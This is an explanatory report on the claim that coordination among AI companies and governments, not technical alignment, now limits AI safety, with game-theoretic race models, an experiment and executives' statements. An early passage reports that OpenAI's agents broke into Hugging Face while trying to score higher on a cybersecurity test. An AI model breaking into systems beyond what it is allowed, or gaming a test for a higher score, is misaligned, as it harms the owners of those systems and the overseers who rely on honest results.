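# Coordination failure as a limit on AI governance, compared with technical alignment research

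## What the coordination argument claims

AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some researchers train models to behave well, some test trained models for deception, and some look for ways to read what a model is computing. AI governance covers the laws, agreements, standards and company policies that determine who may build which systems, how fast, and under what checks. Many people who work on AI risk think governance is now the weaker of the two. Their claim, the coordination argument, is that technical knowledge is less scarce than agreement among companies, governments and regulators to act on what researchers already know about safety.

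Three groups of actors control different decisions. Companies decide what to train and when to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). States control access to hardware through trade policy. The US government, for example, decides whether chipmakers may sell advanced AI chips to China. Regulators and similar bodies write narrower rules. PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid across 13 US states, outlined a plan in January 2026 to make data centres generate their own power or accept limits on their use of the grid, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow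 down. The world’s too busy to help*. None of these decisions sets the pace of AI worldwide. A company that pauses can lose ground to its rivals, an export ban leaves American companies free to race one another, and PJM's rules apply only to its own grid.

### Coordination failure and what it is not

A coordination failure is an outcome that all the actors involved would exchange for another, but that none of them can escape by acting alone. If one actor prefers the current outcome, or could fix the problem alone, it is not a coordination failure and needs a different solution.

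The test for a coordination failure is whether all the actors would choose the same joint change if each were assured that the others would do their part. For a slowdown, each actor would have to be willing to sign a deal that slows everyone down, itself included, and not just want the others to slow down.

Disagreement about the size of the risk fails this test. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026, when several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rejected the idea. Zuckerberg said that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Someone who believes this has no reason to sign a slowdown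 even if their rivals are guaranteed to comply, though evidence about the risk might change their mind.

A real conflict of interest also fails the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed slowdown plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that freezes the ranking suits the leader better than the company in fifth place. It would also reduce sales for a chipmaker like Huang's company, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of his position is belief and how much is interest. If some party would lose from every version of the joint change, somebody has to compensate or overrule that party.

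A regulator may also lack staff or expertise. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, told the Economist that an official without deep technical understanding would find it hard to judge whether a model should be released, and suggested that competitors test each other's models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would probably have to fund so that it could "attract world-class technical talent". Huamani reports both remarks. A regulator that cannot interpret test results needs money and people, and assuring it that all the other regulators will act does not help.

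### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, journalists put a close version of the test question to two of the people best placed to answer it, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter, along with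 Wright's comment that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other players to agree.

Hassabis also shared a stage with Amodei, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei thought AI might surpass humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, while Hassabis spoke of five to ten. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, "but that would require some coordination". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of the Economist, replied: "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said no, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He added that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very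 confident" that the two of them could work that out.

Sources disagree on who said the most quoted line of the session, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Transformer credits Amodei, as do the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who open *Racing to Ruin* with the quotation. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says it in reply to Minton Beddoes's closing remark that everyone should hope for more time. The transcript in Gee (2026), *Letters #314/315*, also names Hassabis. The Forum used speech recognition, which makes mistakes, but since the two transcripts agree, the speaker was probably Hassabis. The attribution matters little because Amodei had already said that he wished for five to ten years.

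The exchange is decent evidence that two leading companies see themselves as caught in a coordination failure, but weak evidence that the whole industry is in one. Hassabis gave Chang a plain yes for Google DeepMind. Amodei said yes with regard to his Western rivals, and said he would want a deal with China if anyone could enforce it. But the test covers all the actors, and neither man could speak for a Chinese developer or the Chinese government. Zuckerberg and Huang said no eight months later. Wright's comment that a person gives up nothing by making a hypothetical promise also applies.

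### Two games with different cures

Game theorists describe this kind of trap with tables of payoffs. Suppose two developers each choose either to hold back or to race. The numbers below are made up, and only their order matters for the basic result. Each cell gives the payoff to the developer choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

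If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a developer who is certain that its rival will hold back still gets more by racing.

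The game changes if the payoff for racing while the rival holds back falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. This could happen because the developer comes to think that even a race it wins could end in disaster, or because a government fines whoever races alone. If the rival races, racing still pays more than holding back, 2 against 1. But if the rival holds back, holding back now pays more, 3 against 2.5. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, because in each of them neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. This is called an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

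In the second game, let *p* be the probability a developer gives to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back will therefore race, even though it prefers joint restraint to every other outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

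Letting each side reliably see what the other is doing may be enough to solve an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, and with these numbers any penalty above 1 for racing alone is enough.

Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, called the Davos exchange a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term in a headline that July. But Hassabis said he would support pausing if the others paused as well, which, if taken at his word, describes an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's model of a technology race includes both games. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. They use the word "coordination" only for the high-risk case. This report uses "coordination failure" for both, since in both games the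 developers can end up with a payoff of 2 each when they would all prefer 3.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) defines coordination failure more narrowly, by five conditions: several independent actors, a two-way choice that can harm others, defection that leaves an actor better off whatever the others do, a joint outcome that everyone would prefer, and barriers to enforcing that outcome. The third condition rules out assurance games. It also fits poorly with one of Dasdan's own examples, the bank run, because in the standard model a depositor who expects the others to leave their money in the bank does best by doing the same.

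### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

People who call coordination the bottleneck can mean it in a strict or a marginal sense. The strict claim is that alignment progress is worthless without coordination. The marginal claim is that alignment progress still helps, but improving coordination would now help more.

A toy calculation shows how a strict bottleneck differs from a weaker constraint. Suppose alignment knowledge scores 0.6 and coordination scores 0.3, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If coordination is a strict bottleneck, the chance of a good outcome equals the lower score, 0.3, and raising alignment to 0.7 doesn't change it. If the chance is instead the product of the two scores, it is 0.18. Raising alignment by 0.1 then adds 0.03, while raising coordination by 0.1 adds 0.06. Improving coordination helps more in this case, but alignment research is still worth doing, and every gain in alignment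 makes later gains in coordination more valuable.

Under the marginal meaning, which factor is binding also depends on how much money and talent it takes to improve each one. If improving coordination by a tenth of a point takes five times as much money and talent as improving alignment by the same amount, the ranking in the second case reverses. From here on, this report uses "binding constraint" in the marginal sense, to mean the factor whose improvement would most raise the chance of a good outcome, given the present level of the others.

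At Davos, Hassabis came close to the marginal version of the argument. He called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and said that fragmented projects racing each other would make it much harder. In his account, researchers lack time, and only coordination can provide it.

### The argument in four premises

1. Competition makes developers take more risk than they would choose jointly.
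2. Alignment results lower risk only if all leading developers apply them and do not spend the gain on speed.
3. Companies, states and regulators pursuing their own interests will not close the gap between the risk they take and the risk they would choose together.
4. The record of other technologies gives no assurance that institutions will close that gap in time.

The conclusion is that coordination is the bottleneck, but how strong a version follows depends on how literally one takes "only if all" in the second premise. Taken literally, it means that the results are useless if even one leading developer ignores them, which supports the strict version. If partial adoption reduces the risk somewhat, the premises support at most the marginal version, and its defenders still need to compare the benefits of more coordination with those of more alignment research.

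The claim about competition has the most backers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei on much else, quoted that sentence and agreed with it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China stand in the way.

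Amodei has also argued for much of the premise about alignment results. In his September essay, he writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that developers must pace the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that many actors can now build powerful AI. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. This is milder than the premise, since he does not say that one careless developer cancels everyone else's work. The clause about speed covers the further possibility that a company that finds a cheaper way to make its models safe may use the savings to release the next one sooner. A later section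 discusses whether better alignment can make up for missing coordination.

The companies themselves now say that self-interest will not close the gap. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who see a race they cannot safely slow on their own and who ask governments and rivals to impose restraint. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted this line alongside Anthropic's wish for the world to have the option to slow or pause. Dasdan gives a theoretical reason why self-interest falls short. Players who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing defectors, but only if they are patient, expect the game to go on indefinitely, and can observe each other's moves. Dasdan argues that AI development does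 not meet these conditions. Zuckerberg and Huang reject the premise because they think liability and the market already provide enough restraint.

Dasdan also makes the most sweeping case from history. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control on eight dimensions, including verification, entry barriers and time scale, and concludes that AI is the harder case on all of them. Hashim argues from the present, citing the Davos meeting where two AI executives asked for international help and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the institutions of collective problem solving were under threat. The coordination argument requires only that nobody can count on institutions to act in time, which is a weaker claim than either of theirs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the problem is how slowly political institutions move. He likens them to Treebeard,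 the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Such slowness is a lack of capacity, and it could cause even a government with no rivals to fail.

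## Why competing developers accept more risk than they would choose together

The coordination argument starts from the claim that competition makes AI developers take more risk than they would choose jointly. Nobody can observe the same AI industry without competition, so most of the support for this claim comes from mathematical models. A model can show that the claim follows from certain assumptions about what developers want and what they lose by being cautious. There is much less evidence on whether real companies fit those assumptions.

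### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

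A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If *n* teams all have the same safety level *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number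 is above 1. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team picks a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

The teams get nothing in return for this risk, because when both cut safety by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays the same and each still wins half the time. If they could bind each other to full safety, their odds of winning would not change and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. But with these numbers, a team gains by cutting safety even if its rival keeps to full safety, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

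The risk depends heavily on the model's parameters. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises it from 50% to 80%. With two teams, either halving the enmity between them or doubling *μ* eliminates it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the companies value as much as their own profits, safety improves as much as it would if enmity were halved, because losing is then less bad for the other companies.

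Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak reduces its safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to do the same to stay ahead.

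*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traced part of this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees a win. If luck also matters, teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and it is often safer for all teams to see one another's capabilities than for each to see only its own. Teams that discover they are nearly level still cut corners. Frontier developers can try one another's released models, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are. Whether that makes their race safer depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, which cannot be determined from either model.

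### When rules help and when they hurt

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a game of many rounds. In each round a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is faster. A developer that always works unsafely has some probability *d* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers copy whoever has been doing well instead of calculating their best move, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

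Suppose that unsafe work is *u* times as fast as safe work and that the final prize outweighs all earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish *u* times sooner than two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *d*, so they do better when *u*(1 − *d*) is above 1, or when *d* is below 1 − 1/*u*. But unsafe behaviour still spreads until *d* reaches 1 − 1/(3*u*), because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe rival it meets. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads when *d* is between 33% and 78%, even though two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones.

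Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off working safely, but they work unsafely, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule, and below 33%, a rule leaves them worse off. Adding more developers raises the upper limit, so rules help in more cases. When the final prize is very far off, developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe work spreads less, and the need for rules shrinks, when a few developers have far more connections than the rest.

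The advice not to regulate low risks depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race. By that measure, a 25% chance of losing everything is worth taking for a 50% gain in speed. If a disaster also hurts the public, rules start to help at a lower level of risk.

### The value of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to estimate how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. The model follows three identical developers in one country through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research,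 and the rest goes to serving customers.

The hazard is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It rises with the AI's capability and falls as developers learn about safety. They learn at a steady rate however fast capability grows, and each year of learning cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

Delay therefore lets developers reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also keeps them at that level longer, exposed to its dangers. The value of a month, *V*, is the net drop in total hazard when everyone takes one more month. At racing speed, *V* is about 8.3%. This is a percentage of hazard added up over the whole period, so it doesn't equal an 8.3-point drop in probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month of that value lowers it to about 73%.

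In the model, *V* shrinks as developers slow down. They accept more delay until *V* falls to the level where another month is no longer worthwhile. Gan calls this level the hurdle.

Under a common rule, all developers wait together, so none loses ground to a rival. The only cost of waiting another month is that profits arrive a month later. With a discount rate *r* of 0.25% a month, the developers accept the delay as long as *V* is at least *r*.

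If each of *N* developers decides alone, and arriving early does not help to win the market, a developer that waits still loses the full *r* but removes only its own share of the hazard, *V*/*N*, because the others carry on. It therefore waits only if *V*/*N* is at least *r*, or equivalently if *V* is at least *Nr*. The factor of *N* comes from the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore leaves out of its own calculation. With three developers, *V* must be at least 0.75%.

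Finally, suppose there is a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early helps a developer win it. The parameter *k* measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds, and *p* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. A developer that waits alone for a month now also loses *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* of its expected payoff, because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Its condition becomes *V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*. In the main example, *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

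| | Developers stop slowing when | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | *V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | *V* = *Nr* | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | *V* = *r* | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

All three developers prefer the common rule because, by Gan's payoff formula, each one's expected value is about 3.3 times as high under the rule as in the race. But each would gain by breaking the rule alone, since a month is worth 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% it would take to persuade a racing developer to wait.

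The common rule in the table nearly halts capability research, giving it only 0.06% of computing power. The developers finish only because their computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, the best result is a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is probably the more useful figure to compare with the 75% chance under the race, because no government or company has proposed anything like a near-halt lasting almost six years.

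### How much of the risk comes from the contest

Gan reports that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. This figure depends on removing the contest before the hazard externality. The racing hurdle can be written as 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where the 2.5% comes from the contest and the 3 from the hazard externality. Without the contest, the hurdle drops to 0.75% and the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 63 points of the 69-point gap.

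If the hazard externality is removed first, the factor of 3 disappears, the hurdle is 2.75%, and the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest next lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is only 39% of the gap. Neither figure for the contest's share is the right one, because the two forces multiply each other and the share depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

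Open publication removes both forces, at least in its ideal form. If every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. A developer that does less research then slows everyone equally. It removes a share of the hazard and bears the same share of the delay, so it stops slowing down where *V* = *r*, the same point as under a common rule.

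This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. In their model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas Gan's developers receive their rivals' results and become equally strong. Real publication would fall short of the ideal, since companies publish with a delay and keep some research to themselves. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would also read the results.

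### What the 75% depends on

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and chose *k* to produce that result, so the model does not show that developers race, either. The calculation does show that if developers go this fast while believing that the risk is 75%, the discount rate and the hazard externality are much too weak to explain it. Something else must be pushing them, and in the model it is the prize.

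Developers may not believe the 75%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the discount rate and the hazard externality are enough to make developers race at least this fast, even with no prize for arriving first. A fast race is therefore weak evidence of fierce competition, because it could also happen if executives, like Zuckerberg and Huang, see little need to slow down.

Even at low risk, developers would choose to go somewhat slower together. A month of delay at racing speed is worth 0.63% at a 10% risk and 0.31% at a 5% risk, both above the 0.25% that the common rule requires. So in the model, competition still adds risk when the danger is small, but it adds much less. When the race carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of that gap, depending on the order in which the factors are removed.

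Several other assumptions also drive the results:

- Developers learn about safety as time passes. If they learned nothing from a month of delay, *V* would be negative at every speed, and not even a common rule would slow them down.
- The prize is half of what the industry stands to gain. If it is a quarter and *k* stays the same, racing developers spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the risk is 49%. If it is three quarters, they race as fast as they can and the risk is 81%.
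- The takeoff takes 18 months at racing speed. If it takes less than about 13 months, no value of *k* makes developers settle on spending half their computing power on capability research.
- Computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the developers do, and income from customers does not count in their payoffs. A company that almost stopped improving its models for years might well struggle to pay for the chips.
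- Each developer picks its research share once and keeps it. It cannot watch its rivals and react, as firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models.
- The danger ends when the takeoff does.

Gan also fixed the safety share at 5%. A later section looks at what happens when developers spend more on safety.

### More competitors, more risk

In Gan's main example, two racing developers face a 53% risk of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four face 81%. Each new developer adds its own computing power to the race and gives every other developer one more rival to take the prize from.

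*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Firms share a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its portion between speed and safety. In the model, the more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed, and the riskier AGI is when it arrives.

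When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may want industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to give up safety for speed. That is plausible, but a market leader that only wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same rules, so public calls for regulation are weak evidence for the model.

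Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous in a crowded market, but they can make it safer when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers.

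More competitors generally mean more risk, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

The broad agreement among these models is not strong evidence that competition adds risk, because that result follows naturally from two assumptions they all share: arriving first is an advantage, and safety work slows development. If safer AI systems sold better, or if safety research also made them more capable, the pressure to take risks would be weaker and might even reverse.

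### An experiment with paired races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people recruited online play a version of the race for money. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

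The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner also risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

At the two higher risk levels, both players would do better if they both held back. Two players who always chose safe would expect 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe would expect about 27 each at a maximum risk of 60% and about 7 at 90%. Participants in both groups still chose unsafe 56% of the time. Those in the 10% group chose unsafe 64% of the time, but this was not a coordination failure, because at that risk level a pair who always chose unsafe would expect slightly more points than a pair who always chose safe.

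Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that a person's general taste for risk would predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. The 10% group made unsafe choices significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk.

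The paper's main findings come from exploratory regressions, which the researchers ran on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants after their predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rivals. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a participant also chose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. Even this pattern was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, where it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

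The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but the difference was barely significant in one regression and not significant in another. Among participants who had just chosen unsafe while the rival played safe, the estimate went the other way, with those in the lead more likely to choose unsafe again. The researchers also warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

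An experiment like this can show that people who are not especially fond of risk will take a lot of it in a race, and that they tend to match what a rival does. Companies might behave the same way, but we cannot tell from the experiment how strongly. The participants were strangers with a few pounds at stake, who spent about 20 minutes on the task and could not talk to each other. Companies have boards, investors and lawyers. When their products fail, other people get hurt, whereas a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk.

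The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so the data cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much from the higher pay for unsafe choices. Having some people play the same task alone would be an easy way to find out.

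## When rivals hold back out of self-interest

Real companies can react to what their rivals do, unlike Armstrong's teams and Gan's developers. A company also has a selfish reason to hold back, since a disaster would end its profits along with everyone else's. If that reason is strong enough, competing developers will slow down without a regulator or a treaty, and competition will not push them into risks they would refuse if they decided together.

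### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, and its level sets a safety threshold. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below this threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

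The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which here means advancing together exactly as fast as safety does. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b* a year if both race, but at only *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace.

In the simplest case, the hazard *h* is the same however far past the threshold the leader goes. If both firms start at the threshold and the discount rate is *r*, joint racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) per dollar of current profit, and joint pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

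Suppose *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.6. Profits then grow by 10% a year in a race and 6% a year under pacing. The firms give up four percentage points of growth to avoid the hazard, so both prefer pacing once the hazard is at least 4% a year.

Slowing down alone costs more, because the rival does not slow down in return. A firm that is slightly ahead and holds at the threshold loses (1 − *g*)*a*, or 12% a year, and it avoids the hazard only until its rival overtakes it. Against a rival that always races, holding back therefore pays only when the hazard is above 12%. The two cutoffs divide the model into three regions:

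| Hazard a year | Joint racing | Joint pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Stable, and both firms prefer it | Not stable |
| 4% to 12% | Stable | Stable, and both firms prefer it |
| Above 12% | Not stable | Stable, and both firms prefer it |

At 4%, pacing becomes both better for the two firms and sustainable, for example if each threatens to race forever if the other speeds up. But they may still race, since racing remains stable up to 12%. Between 4% and 12%, the firms are in an assurance game and can get stuck in a race that both would like to leave. Above 12%, self-interest rules out a race in which both firms go at full speed no matter what.

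Even then, the firms may already be too far past the threshold. They would have to pause until safety catches up, and the hazard continues during the pause. With a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 8%, two evenly matched firms will wait about three years at most. If safety needs longer than that, both would rather race. Even if restraint is in everyone's interest today, a few more years of racing can change that.

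The 4% threshold also depends on how fast AI profits grow. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 50% a year, the threshold would be 20%. Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds (see the next section).

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. At a hazard of 3% a year, they race and neither wants a deal, even though ten years of racing carries a 26% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they counted any of the harm to society. Below the threshold, then, the firms have no coordination failure, but they may still impose a risk that the public would refuse.

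### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm's threat to match a rival's racing works only if the firm notices that the rival has sped up. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build up a lead, which it keeps when its rival finds out and starts racing too.

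Below the lower cutoff, no pacing deal lasts, however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible at any lag, though joint racing is also stable whenever there is a lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15%, the longest tolerable lag is about 8 months at a hazard of 4.5%, 17 months at 5%, and six and a half years at 8%. Firms that are barely convinced of the danger therefore need the fastest disclosure. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could provide it, and a later section describes this and other methods of checking.

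### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart development once they have stopped. In this model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, so it disappears when both firms stop. The firms keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends between two limits. The lower limit is how far a firm would take the technology if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it wrongly assumed that the rival was about to stop. At the upper limit, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on.

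With the profit formula from the September paper, the two limits are equal, and the firms stop when the hazard reaches *a*. If they could choose together, they would stop earlier, at *a* − *b*, because they would count the profit that each firm's progress takes from the other. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and grows by about half each year, with *a* and *b* as before. The firms would stop after 1.7 years if they chose together, with a 12% risk of disaster by then, and after 4.5 years if they chose separately, with a 46% risk.

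This is good evidence that a race need not go on forever, but it does not refute the claim that competition adds risk. Even with perfect information and perfectly rational rivals, the firms in this example run about four times the risk they would have chosen together. The September model is more favourable to restraint, partly because a firm can start again and so punish a rival for speeding up.

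Restraint is also harder if the danger continues after everyone stops. Stopping then protects firms only from further increases in the hazard, so they have no reason to stop if it is severe but no longer growing. A uniform increase in the hazard even prolongs the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect. In the September model the danger also continues during a pause, but pausing still helps because safety eventually catches up.

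### Delay and trust

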